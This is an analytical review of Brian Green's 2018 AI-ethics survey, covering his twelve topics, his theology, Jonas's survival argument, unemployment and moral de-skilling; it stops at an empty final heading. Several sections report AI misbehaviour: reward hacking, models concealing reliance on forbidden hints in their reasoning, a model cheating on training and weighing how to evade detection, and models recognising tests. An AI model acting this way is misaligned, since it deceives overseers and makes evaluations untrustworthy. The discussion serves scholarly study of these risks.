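# Brian Patrick Green's "Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence" (2018)

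## The article, its twelve topics and its Christian framing

*Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a 23-page survey of the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) by Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California. Green covers twelve topics in a page or two each, from whether a system works to what AI may do to the human spirit. He wrote for Christian ethicists and moral theologians, arguing that AI would soon affect nearly every institution and that scholars who ignored it would lose track of what was happening in society and lose some of their credibility. He offers the list as a "comprehensive set of issues" for later theological research and, more modestly, as the start of a conversation, rather than defending a single thesis.

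### Author, journal and earlier versions

In 2018 Green was director of technology ethics at Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and an adjunct teacher in the School of Engineering. He told Charles Camosy (2019), in *Church needed as moral voice as AI technology expands, expert says*, that he trained in genetics, found that laboratory work did not suit him, and joined a Jesuit volunteer programme that sent him to teach high school in the Marshall Islands for two years. American nuclear tests have left about a tenth of that country seriously radioactive, and the rising sea threatens all of it. During his doctoral studies at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, Green came to see both disasters as cases of people turning nature into a weapon, deliberately with the nuclear tests and accidentally with the rising sea. The 2018 article mentions nuclear weapons throughout.

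Scientia et Fides is an open-access journal on science and religion. The theology faculty of Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, publishes it twice a year with a research group on science, reason and faith at the University of Navarra. Two outside experts review each submission in a double-blind process. Authors may use the methods of any discipline as long as they bring science and religion into dialogue.

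Green developed the article in stages. On 24 October 2017 he presented nine areas of concern to a panel at Santa Clara. On 3 November he gave a longer paper to the Pacific Coast Theological Society in Berkeley, at a conference on AI. Jenkins (2018) reported in *The (holy) ghost in the machine* that the conference drew representatives of several Christian traditions. On 21 November the Markkula Center put an adaptation online, Green's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, which covered ten areas. His Pope John XXIII Memorial Lecture at the University of the Pacific, on 21 March 2018, covered twelve. He submitted *Ethical Reflections* on 1 June, and it appeared on 9 October.

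Green added two topics to the article that were not in his web list, dependency and social-psychological effects. Dependency had been a single question under technical safety. He left out the web list's discussion of surveillance through cameras and always-on household microphones, and its mention of "killer robots" as an example of malicious use. In the web list he also called banning or relinquishing certain technologies the most prudent solution. Under the same heading in the article, he proposes no ban and asks people to become better at controlling themselves.

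### The twelve topics

Green attaches a short question to nine of the topics and a slogan to the other three. The last column of the table lists any religious material he uses under each heading.

| | Topic | Green's question or slogan | Religious material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Function and safety | Does it work? | None |
| 2 | Transparency, opacity and privacy | Can it be understood? | Trust in God; the Waze app; 2 Timothy |
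| 3 | Immense capacity for evil | How shall it be limited? | Deuteronomy |
| 4 | Immense capacity for good | How shall it be used? | A passing thought that AI might teach theology |
| 5 | Bias in data and training sets | Will it be fair? | None |
| 6 | AI-induced unemployment | What will everyone do? | The decline of religion; religion as a source of purpose |
| 7 | Growing socio-economic inequality | Who gets what? | None |
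| 8 | Automating ethics and moral de-skilling | Lack of practice makes imperfect | None |
| 9 | Robot consciousness and rights | No robot justice, no peace? | None |
| 10 | Dependency | No going back | None |
| 11 | Social-psychological effects | Too little and too much | The role of religious communities |
| 12 | Effects on the human spirit | What will this mean for humanity? | Love, sin and the relationship with God |

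The article's headings leave out several of its subjects. Green discusses privacy under transparency, where he mostly means the machine's privacy. He says that the difficulty of finding out why a machine-learning system produced a given output, known as opacity, gives the system's internal "thoughts" a sort of privacy. But he argues that privacy is a right of weak agents, such as individual people, while transparency is a duty of strong ones, such as governments. Because AI systems are tools, he thinks they ought to be transparent, and more so the more power they have. He does not separately discuss what companies and governments do with personal data.

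Military uses have no heading either. Green raises them in the opening pages, where he describes a drone that recommends a target and an underwater robot that was built to kill starfish on the Great Barrier Reef but could hunt people if its software were adjusted. He returns to them under bias, where a badly trained system mistakes harmless data for a nuclear attack, and under robot rights, where he mentions lethal autonomous weapons. He discusses existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably final catastrophe, mainly under the third topic, where he borrows the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that ethics must first of all keep humanity in existence.

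The article's failure to list energy use among AI's dangers is harder to explain. In July 2017 Green told Camosy that two dangers of AI were certain, its enormous energy use and the inequality and mass unemployment it would bring. The article has two headings for inequality and unemployment but none for energy use. It mentions energy under the capacity for good, where the example is that DeepMind, Google's AI company, had cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centres by 40 percent.

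### Green's definitions

Green clarifies some terms before turning to his topics. He declines to define intelligence and describes AI loosely, as something that "seeks to re-create particular aspects of human intelligence in computerized form". He admits that the term can cover almost anything a computer can do. This vagueness does little harm because the survey's topics mostly concern what happens to people.

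He also separates systems that recommend from systems that act without human approval. Amazon's website suggests a book but does not send it unasked, and the drone in his example does not fire without permission. A self-driving car is meant to take the human out of the loop, so it has to be extraordinarily good at making decisions before anyone can call it safe. The distinction is useful for assigning responsibility, but human approval may be a weaker check than the distinction implies. Green himself explained why in his 2017 interview with Camosy. If a military simulation recommends barbaric tactics as the most efficient way to win, the generals can still refuse, but refusing will look illogical and they will be tempted to follow the recommendation.

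The remaining clarification can mislead a present-day reader because Green treats "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "strong AI" and "full AI" as names for artificial consciousness. The philosopher John Searle, whom Green cites, did use "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. But AGI commonly means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, whether or not it feels anything. "Strong AI" also had a looser meaning by 2018, and Jenkins, writing that May, explained it as the effort to build devices with intellectual ability equal to a human's. So when Green calls himself agnostic on the subject, he means that he is unsure whether machines can be conscious. He takes the prospect of machines outperforming people seriously enough to build his twelfth topic on it. By 2019, when his list had grown to sixteen topics, he was teaching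 robot consciousness and AGI as separate issues.

### The view behind the article

Green describes the paper as "framed primarily philosophically, yet in a manner consistent with Christian theology". Consistency is a modest standard, and he does not argue that the paper meets it. He leaves aside the soul and the doctrine that God made human beings in God's image, which other Christians were discussing in relation to AI at the time. The theologian Ilia Delio told Jenkins that the freedom to answer a call into relationship belongs only to the human person "as an image of God". The Catholic scholar Levi Checketts wondered whether anyone could baptize an AI, though Green had told Camosy that baptism would not be a question yet.

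Green (2017) sets out his theological position more fully in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress*, an article in the journal *Religions*. He defends the Church against its reputation as an enemy of technology. Monks drained swamps and built mills, and churches spread the mechanical clock across Europe. He treats the Church's prohibitions, from the crossbow in 1139 to nuclear weapons and artificial contraception, as exceptions to its long enthusiasm for technology. He thinks theology neglected the subject, and could safely do so while human beings were weak.

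Green also makes that last point in his survey of AI. People once had to use their own muscles to kill one another, he writes, but now a phone call could end civilization in half an hour. Because weakness no longer restrains people, ethics has to. He uses the same idea to explain why the Church has come to sound so negative, since heads of state need counsel against war and babies do not. He repeated the point to a reporter in March 2018 (Samuel and McKenna, 2018, *The Vatican Is Wooing Silicon Valley*). In the survey, his example of limited power is a Roman emperor rather than a baby. However mad the emperor was, he had to march or sail his troops to his enemies and could not burn them in minutes.

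In 2017 Green based the duty to prevent extinction on Benedict XVI, for whom the Church must "above all protect mankind from self-destruction", and on Francis's encyclical *Laudato Si'*. He listed AI as an extinction threat beside climate change, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. In 2018 he bases the duty on Jonas and mentions neither pope. He also leaves out a useful point from the 2017 article, where he quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that man's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men" and concedes that a few decision-makers may hold everyone else at their mercy. In the 2018 survey he writes mostly about what "we" can do and how "we" must restrain ourselves. If the power belongs to a few, self-restraint by everyone else will not help much, and the argument needs the institutions Green called for in 2017.

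### God, Waze and the Bible

One passage in the survey compares trust in an opaque machine with trust in God. Green calls God a "superintelligence", a word he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and says that humans cannot understand what God is doing and can only trust that it is right. He suggests that they may soon have the same sort of faith in AI systems. His example is Waze, a navigation app whose odd directions often turn out well because it draws on far more information than any driver has. But he cautions that Waze "is not the god of travel and traffic", and that it has blind spots and can give very bad advice.

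Green credits the example to Robert Barron, then an auxiliary bishop of Los Angeles, who told the story in his 2015 Word on Fire column, *The “Waze” of Providence*. Barron was driving to a meeting when the app sent him off the expressway about 25 miles short of the city, led him slowly through side streets, and brought him back to the same road. He pounded the dashboard. A colleague later told him that a tanker had spilled its load near where he had turned off. Barron reasons in the opposite direction from Green, using his readers' existing trust in the app to recommend trust in God, who also "recalculates" when people stray.

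The details of the story weaken the comparison between trusting Waze and trusting God. Barron trusted Waze because it had repeatedly got him to his destination and because, when it seemed to fail, someone could explain why it had not. A believer trusts God for other reasons, chiefly God's goodness, which people don't attribute to a traffic app. The comparison is plausible as a prediction that people will defer to systems they do not understand, but it gives them no reason to do so, and Green's own demand that powerful tools be transparent is a reason not to.

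The three biblical references matter less to Green's argument. He cites 2 Timothy 4:3–4, on people who prefer agreeable teachers to true ones, along with "fake news" as evidence that an AI trained to please its users might learn to lie to them. At the end of his case for self-control, he cites Deuteronomy 30:19, "choose life", introducing it with the words "in different terminology". The verse is more important in the *Religions* article, where Green combines it with Thomas Aquinas's principle that good is to be done and evil avoided to derive his rule for telling good technologies from bad.

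Exodus 20 plays a larger part in Green's argument. In his conclusion he argues that AI, like other technology, gives people more of what they already want, so the outcome depends on the quality of their wants. He therefore turns to the commandments against coveting, which require people not only to refrain from evil but also not to want it. For support he cites Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who according to Green warned that people must give up even their desire for the worst technologies. He also quotes John XXIII, the only pope he cites, who in *Pacem in Terris* called for a disarmament that would "reach men's very souls".

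Both texts are more practical than Green suggests. He uses what they say about inner change but leaves out the external controls they propose. Joy (2000) does say that desires and habits drive the development of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but by relinquishment he means limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His models are the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, with inspections and a code of conduct for scientists. *Pacem in Terris*, which the Vatican issued in 1963, likewise calls for a ban on nuclear weapons and "an effective system of mutual control". The change of soul that John XXIII wants there is from fear to mutual trust between nations, and does not concern coveting.

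### How much depends on faith

Green adapted the web list from a paper for theologians, and most of the arguments survive with nearly all the theology removed. Nine of the twelve topics need no religious premise. Safety, bias, dependency, inequality and the capacity for good rest on claims about machines and economies, while moral de-skilling and the treatment of robots rest largely on Aristotle's view that people form their character by practice. Green uses scripture to illustrate his points about transparency and the capacity for evil, but he has already made those points in other terms.

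Green's discussions of unemployment and social-psychological effects depend only partly on his Christian framing. Anyone can worry about millions of people without work or friends, but Green also asks what life is for and doubts that people left to themselves will "decide well". That doubt assumes a standard of a good life, which he does not state at that point and which a reader without his faith may not share. He ends the eleventh topic by asking what religious communities might do about loneliness, a practical question that a sociologist could take up.

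Green needs theology only for the twelfth topic, and there only to answer the question. The question is almost word for word the same in the article and the web list: if human identity has to do with intelligence, what becomes of people whom machines surpass at everything? The web list's answer is only that intelligence may matter less than people suppose. In the article, Green adds that the capacity to love matters more, which a secular reader can accept without accepting his further claim that nothing but sin can come between a person and God.

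The plea for reforming desire falls in between. Green grounds it in the commandments, but Joy, looking for an ethical basis for restraint, recommended a book by the Dalai Lama. Green had proposed a more demanding test in 2017, when he told Camosy that the priorities should always be love of God and love of neighbour, and that society should carefully regulate or even ban AI where it distracts people from God. No one could defend that rule without theology, and Green left it out of the survey.

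## Safety, opacity, bias, dependence and human survival

### Safety

Green first asks whether a technology works and whether it is safe. He calls safety "a social construction". Motorcycles are riskier than cars, yet some people judge them safe and others don't. He thinks managers, engineers, consumers, voters, officials, courts and insurers will likewise decide together whether an AI system is safe.

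That describes how a society decides which risks to accept. The decision doesn't change the size of a risk, since a car with bad brakes will crash just as often whatever voters and insurers conclude. The motorcycle example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the rider chose the danger and bears much of it. A pedestrian hasn't chosen the risk from a self-driving car, and in Green's account she has little say in it beyond her vote.

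Green takes the idea of a "safe exit", a way for a system to fail without disaster, from an engineering ethics textbook. A self-driving car that suddenly hands control back to the driver at 70 miles per hour on a sharp curve has no safe exit. A car that slows down and pulls over has a better one. He thinks the same is true of a car that takes curves slowly and makes the driver keep hands on the wheel at all times. This second design is hard to reconcile with his remark that the entire purpose of such a car is to drive itself. It also relies on a driver who is paying attention and still knows how to drive, while his discussion of dependency raises the worry that people will stop learning.

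For faults in the machine itself he quotes five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. A cleaning robot illustrates each of them:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for a room free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
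- Scalable oversight: it should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but checking every such decision during training would cost too much.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

Green classes these as problems of function, then turns to how people use technology. He returns to the idea behind reward hacking once, when he discusses machines that explain themselves, but not when he discusses the fear of a robot rebellion, where he needed it most.

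### Who owes transparency, and to whom

Green argues that anyone who judges a case must first know the facts, and that a machine-learning system may obscure them. People may follow a bad recommendation, or reject a good one that looks bad, without ever learning the reasons for it. He advises them to widen their "error-bars" and take fewer risks.

Green's rule that the strong owe transparency and the weak have a right to privacy is hard to apply when a strong system holds private information about weak people. For example, a hospital AI that decides which patients get intensive care has great power over them, so it should be open to inspection, but it also contains their medical records. Disclosing the method while keeping the records private may not work. Green himself observes, in discussing bias, that neural networks "effectively merge a computer program with the data that is given to it",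 so someone who can examine the whole network may be able to recover some of that data. His proposal that an AI keep a record of its "thoughts" adds to the difficulty, because a record of how the system reasoned about a patient would itself be a medical record.

Green says who must be transparent but not to whom. If the rule also specified an audience, the hospital example need not be a counterexample. The hospital could owe a full account to an inspector bound by confidentiality, and owe each patient an account of her own case, without owing the public either one.

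### The 13-gigabyte proof

Green also doubts that people could follow an AI's explanation, even an honest one. His example is a 2014 computer proof of the "Erdos discrepancy problem", in a file larger than Wikipedia. He writes that such explanations might be true, "but humans will never know for sure".

In the 1930s, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for any infinite list of +1s and −1s and any limit C, there is some step d for which adding up the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on eventually gives a total above C or below −C. A person can check the case C = 1 by hand. If the list starts with +1, the second term must be −1, or the first two would add up to 2. The fourth must then be +1, or the second and fourth would add up to −2. Continuing like this fixes every term up to the twelfth, but then the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth add up to −2, which breaks the limit.

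Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, settled only the next case, C = 2. They turned the question into a very large logical formula and ran a program that searches for solutions. It found a list of 1,160 terms that stays within the limit and showed that no list of 1,161 terms does. The proof of the second result took up 13 gigabytes, and a separate program had already verified it when the paper came out. Within months they had cut the proof to 850 megabytes, as they reported in *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (2014), and the checking program checked the new version in about five and a half hours. Tao (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, then proved the conjecture for every C, in an ordinary paper that other mathematicians can read.

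All of this happened before Green wrote, so he was wrong about his own example. Proof checking has also improved a great deal since then. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that a DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

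Some of the worry remains, because a checker gives people grounds for believing a theorem without helping them understand why it is true. Konev and Lisitsa themselves acknowledged that one might doubt how far their file counted as a proof. Checkers also depend on mathematics having exact rules for what follows from what. There are no such rules for deciding whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend, and people most need explanations for decisions of that kind.

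### Explanations that please

Green suggests that AI systems may need an "introspective capacity" that reports in plain language what they are doing. He wants it to explain causes (which input led to which output) as well as aims. But he warns that training could undermine this capacity through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If people reward the explanations they like, the system will get better at producing explanations that people like. Those explanations will stay accurate only as long as people can tell when an appealing explanation is wrong.

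Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested almost exactly this. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and instructed it not to use the solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answered. To check whether it had used the solution, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points lower with the unrelated solution, but the rate at which responses acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

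They then had a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge, choose the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The rise in accuracy came largely from selecting better answers rather than more copied ones, since the benefit of having the solution available shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. However, the reward model could not detect the copying, and it scored correct answers higher when they did not mention the solution.

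A companion experiment gives stronger evidence that rewards can make the hidden behaviour worse. The model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person in a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answers, the rate of stereotyped choices rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent, and the influence of the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose by only 7 points. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the deception by giving the reward model information about whether an answer changed when they removed the forbidden clue.

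Larger models often disclose more than this. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases the hint changed the model's answer to the wrong one. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. A different way of classifying the same responses gave 82.6 percent overall, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

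The pattern across hints only partly fits the idea of a machine that learns to please. Models most often acknowledged using an answer key that someone had obtained without authorization (79.4 percent), which one would expect such a machine to hide. They acknowledged deferring to a Stanford professor less often (53.9 percent), and sticking to an answer they had supposedly given before least often (35.5 percent). The gap between the models' reasoning and their final answers is more worrying for Green's purposes. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their answers to the user only 28.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

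How bad these results are depends on what people want from an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a high standard: a faithful explanation must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors relate. An explanation that leaves out a decisive hint clearly fails that standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on it. This is a fair objection to simple word counts, but it doesn't help a patient or borrower who wanted to know which factor decided the outcome.

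Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the nearest thing to Green's introspective capacity. One copy of a model turns the numbers inside another copy into text, and a third copy tries to rebuild the numbers from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't depend on human approval of the text. Auditors looking for a motive that researchers had secretly trained into a model found it 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent without it. The descriptions can still be wrong, and sometimes quote phrases that the original text never contained.

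They are also poor at giving causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and tried to predict which changes to a prompt would stop them. Google's Gemma model, for example, misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but misdescribed it only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Three tools for reading a model's internal states, including Anthropic's, did not improve the predictions. The text from Anthropic's tool usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but where a change did alter the behaviour, the text stated the connection between them, which is what Green wanted the machine to report, only 0.6 percent of the time. For now, changing the input and running the model again is more reliable than asking the model why it did something.

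### Bias, games and backup systems

An AI that learns from biased data will be biased, and Green cites cases in word associations, photo captions and criminal sentencing. He thinks people should delay dangerously biased systems until they improve, which is one of the article's firmer practical demands. But he asks "Will it be fair?" without saying what fairness would require, and cleaner data cannot settle that. He also treats a system that wrongly reports a nuclear attack as an example of bias. That error would be catastrophic, but it wouldn't necessarily treat anyone unfairly, so it belongs with safety problems such as the cleaning robot moved from an office to a factory.

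Green's hopes for AI rest largely on games. DeepMind began by training its systems to play them, on the theory that a system can "win" at anything people can set up as a game. One such win was saving energy on cooling Google's data centres. Green wonders whether the same approach might work for nutrition, sanitation, taxes, terrorism or nuclear war. It suits energy because energy use can be measured and nearly everyone wants to reduce it. People have no agreed score for politics, and a system that maximized a bad one would fall under Green's own warning about Goodhart's law. He does see the difficulty in education, asking whether personal AI teachers would really improve schooling or only save money by putting millions of human teachers out of work.

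Dependence, as he describes it, comes from success. The more reliable a technology is, the fewer alternatives people keep. Households with unreliable electricity have wood or kerosene for cooking, and households with good electricity usually don't, so a long power cut hurts them more. A centrally coordinated network of self-driving cars would be efficient until a software fault or an attack brought it down, and by then people might have forgotten how to drive, or their cars might have no controls. Green compares this with the 2011 earthquake in Japan, where the Fukushima nuclear meltdown added a technological disaster to a natural one. (He makes a similar argument about moral judgment under another heading.)

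The mechanism Green describes is real, but his slogan, "No going back", makes it sound inevitable. Hospitals in countries with reliable electricity still keep generators because regulators and insurers require them. The groups that set safety standards can also decide to pay for spare capacity, and Green himself ends by advising a balance between efficiency and robustness.

### The argument from Jonas

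The argument for human survival that Green takes from Jonas has four steps:

1. There can be no ethics without creatures capable of it.
2. Before people built large numbers of nuclear weapons, they could not choose to wipe themselves out, so ethics could take their existence for granted.
3. Now they can.
4. Keeping humanity in existence must therefore be the paramount goal of ethics.

The last step does not follow from the others. An orchestra cannot play without air, but supplying air is not the highest aim of music. To get from a precondition to a goal, Green needs to add that it is good for ethical creatures to exist, and he gives no argument for that. He also does not need Jonas's principle to condemn a nuclear war that kills everyone, since ordinary morality already forbids killing billions of people. The principle adds to ordinary morality only where extinction would wrong no particular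 person, for instance if everybody freely decided to have no children, and it is hardest to defend in such cases.

Someone has to be alive to fulfill any ethical duty, and extinction is irreversible. These are strong reasons to rank survival near the top of ethical priorities, but they don't make it paramount. If survival were paramount, a government could defend tyranny, or the killing of innocent people, by showing that it lowered the risk of extinction. Jonas partly guarded against this by asking for the permanence of genuinely human life, a qualification missing from Green's summary.

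Green writes that ethics requires humans to exist, but he adds in a parenthesis "or at least some material, free, and rational creatures", which creates another difficulty. He presumably includes "material" to exclude God and the angels. But if other creatures would satisfy the condition, his argument supports preserving moral agents in general, and his slogan "No human; no ethics" is false. This concession is awkward in an article about AI because machines are material and Green does not rule out that one might some day have a mind. If free and rational machines replaced humanity, ethics would continue and his argument would give no reason to object.

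Green could answer that humans are the only known creatures capable of ethics, so for now protecting ethics means protecting humans. That is a good reply as long as it remains true. To defend human survival whatever machines become, he would have to say that humans matter for their own sake. The Christian doctrine of the image of God provides that premise, but he does not use it.

### Misuse and misalignment

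The danger Green describes comes mainly from people, although he says that AI "presents an existential risk to humanity". He writes that AI will find new ways to do harm "at the bidding of its human masters" and that it makes them more effective at whatever they choose, good or evil. In his military examples, a drone needs a person's permission to fire, and a starfish-killing robot would threaten swimmers only if somebody altered its software. He uses the robot to show that any program that can identify wildlife can also help to hunt it.

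The false report of a nuclear attack is a second route to catastrophe, and an important one because no one has to intend the catastrophe. Green's remedy for misuse, that people should learn to control themselves before they become more powerful, would do little to prevent it. Prevention would require engineers to test the system against unfamiliar data and officers to have the time and authority to doubt it.

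Green discusses a third possibility, misalignment, in only one sentence. A misaligned AI system works against its makers' wishes without anyone having misused it. In his discussion of moral skill, Green says that an AI bent on acting against what people want could be "quite risky", then immediately turns to how automation affects human character. He raises a related issue when he discusses the fear that mistreated robots will rise up against humanity. He replies that this fear assumes either that robots have consciousness and volition, which may be impossible, or that hackers turn huge numbers of them against people.

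This is a good answer to stories about revenge, but it doesn't address misalignment, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without feeling or resenting anything. The cleaning robot from his first topic disables its own vision because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. A more capable system with a similarly flawed goal could interfere with the people who check its work.

Something of this kind has happened on a small scale. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task. The company's tool for turning internal states into text indicated that the model had considered how to avoid detection. Such readings can be mistaken, but the model cheated whether or not this one is accurate. The cheating required no hacker, and we can recognize that the model did something its trainers did not want without settling whether it is conscious. Cheating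 on a training task is far less serious than threatening human survival, so the case is evidence for the mechanism but provides little evidence of how far it could go.

The same tool also exposed a problem with answering Green's opening question, "Does it work?" In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the readings showed signs 16 percent of the time that the model recognized it was being tested, though it never said so. They showed such signs less than 1 percent of the time in ordinary conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results are weaker evidence of what it will do once people depend on it.

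## Work, moral skill, machine consciousness and human identity

### Income and purpose

Someone who loses a job to a machine may lose income, a sense of purpose, or both. Green starts with purpose, asking what millions of drivers, teachers and lawyers will do with their time. He fears that some will turn to extremism, and takes the recent growth of ethno-nationalism and terrorism as a warning about people with "too much time on their hands". He offers no evidence that people who joined these movements were idle. He also concedes that many people, perhaps most, find meaning in family, religion, community, hobbies or sports teams rather than in work.

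Lost income is the wider problem, since even people who hate their jobs have to pay the rent. Green expects the owners of AI to collect the money that once went to wages. Many goods may get cheaper, but this won't help people without money. He thinks technical skill and ownership of capital will decide who has power. Ownership looks safer, because AI may also replace technical workers.

Mass unemployment of the kind Green describes has not arrived. In the United States, AI's effect so far seems to be a longer search for work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but once unemployed they took longer to find new ones. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The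 Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 and found no significant rise in unemployment, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching. These findings are compatible because Kaymak compared occupations, while Fairlie and Wu mainly compared graduates with other groups and with earlier summers.

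### Money that people can spend only on others

Green mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but finds it hard to see how some nations would make the transition. He would rather pay people for loving one another and creating beauty, which he thinks they do better than AI. He says society badly underpays those who look after children and the elderly or run soup kitchens. He suggests a "universal payment-for-others", money that people could not spend on themselves but could use to pay others for their work or reward them for good deeds.

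To use invented numbers, suppose four neighbours have no income except the $1,000 a month that the government gives each of them. Under a basic income, each can spend $1,000 on food and rent. Under payment-for-others, Ana might pay Ben $600 and Carla $400, while Ben pays Carla $1,000, Carla pays Ana $700 and Ben $300, and Dev pays Ana and Ben $500 each. Green doesn't say whether people may spend what they receive as they like, but they must be allowed to, or nobody could buy food.

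| | Own spending money under a basic income | Must pay to others under payment-for-others | Own spending money under payment-for-others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Ben | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Carla | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Dev | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The government spends $4,000 either way. Payment-for-others gives people a reason to do useful things for their neighbours, and Green hopes it would maintain their skills as workers and very small-scale managers. But Dev, who is ill and knows few people, ends the month with nothing. He may be able to hire Ben to mend his roof, but it is unclear whether that counts as spending the money on himself. If it doesn't, neither should buying bread, which is the baker's work, and the scheme becomes close to a basic income.

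Ana and Ben could also agree to pay each other $1,000 for trivial favours. The scheme would then be a basic income for anyone with a trusted friend, and would leave out people without one. To prevent this, officials would have to judge which good deeds were real, which would undo much of the decentralization that Green likes. An unconditional payment of $600, with another $400 for others, would at least let Dev buy food. Green does not propose this, and his later list of sixteen topics includes basic income but not payment-for-others.

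### How people might lose moral skill

Moral de-skilling is the loss of skill in moral judgment when machines make decisions that would have given people practice. Green takes the idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who introduced it in a 2015 article and developed it in her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*. He starts from Aristotle's remark that good judgment needs experience. Children can be kind and well behaved, but they do not know enough to be wise. Adults learn by making choices, so if AI chooses for them, their judgment may decay or never develop. Green writes that AI systems are like children to us now but could become more like our parents.

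The argument depends on how much practice automation takes away. A loan officer whose bank automates her decisions no longer weighs a stranger's hardship against the risk of default, but she still has to deal fairly with her colleagues and family. Ferdman, in *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, distinguishes between handing over repetitive tasks, which may do no harm, and tasks that give people challenge and practice in discernment. Green says that perhaps AI should be kept out of "certain types of moral decision-making", but he doesn't name them.

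Green's later list contains a more useful example. Airline pilots fly by hand at take-off and landing to maintain their skills, although the autopilot could do it. A judge could similarly write down her own choice of sentence before looking at a computer's recommendation.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that losing practice in moral skills is the main danger. Vallor argued that soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons remotely might never acquire the moral skills that war demands. Her model of those skills was Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between advancing American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd replies that Thompson's courage had roots outside war, in his church, the Boy Scouts and a family that opposed racism. He adds that if war alone could teach such virtues, most soldiers would see too little combat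 to learn them, and civilians would have no standing to judge an army.

Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical de-skilling by changing what an institution can do. He compares this to basketball, where a rule change can make a good player worse even though her body and training stay the same. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more strikes. Officials defended them by arguing that the technology itself did not break the laws of war. Hovd thinks this reasoning hid the effect of scale, including what it was like for civilians to live under aircraft that might fire at any time. Drone operators and generals could be as conscientious as before and still fail to see that the morality of their actions had changed.

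This is a good account of how decent people can go wrong together, but it is less clearly an account of lost skill, since nobody's judgment has decayed. It also calls for a different remedy, because practising individual decisions would not have shown anyone the cumulative effect of the drone campaign. Somebody needed the job of adding up the strikes and their effects. Hovd's use of Thompson is less convincing. Thompson may have learned his values at home, but he acted on them because he could see what was happening on the ground. A remote supervisor with the same upbringing might see much less.

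### Can AI teach moral judgment?

Green also suggests that AI could improve moral judgment. Students might use virtual reality to practise on hundreds of historical and fictional cases. He is cautious, because people are already bad at moral education and AI may do no better. He doesn't mention that this idea conflicts with Vallor's view of the military virtues. Hovd quotes her as saying that people cannot acquire these virtues in a classroom "or even in a simulator". She thought people needed to face situations with lifelong moral consequences to acquire them.

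Flight simulators teach people to fly by copying the physics of a real aircraft and showing students when they have crashed. The designers of a moral simulator, however, would have to decide which choices count as wrong, and students might learn the designers' opinions rather than good judgment. A simulator could avoid some of this by training people to notice things, such as a frightened witness or a missing document, and leaving the verdict to discussion with a teacher.

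### Evidence from colonoscopy

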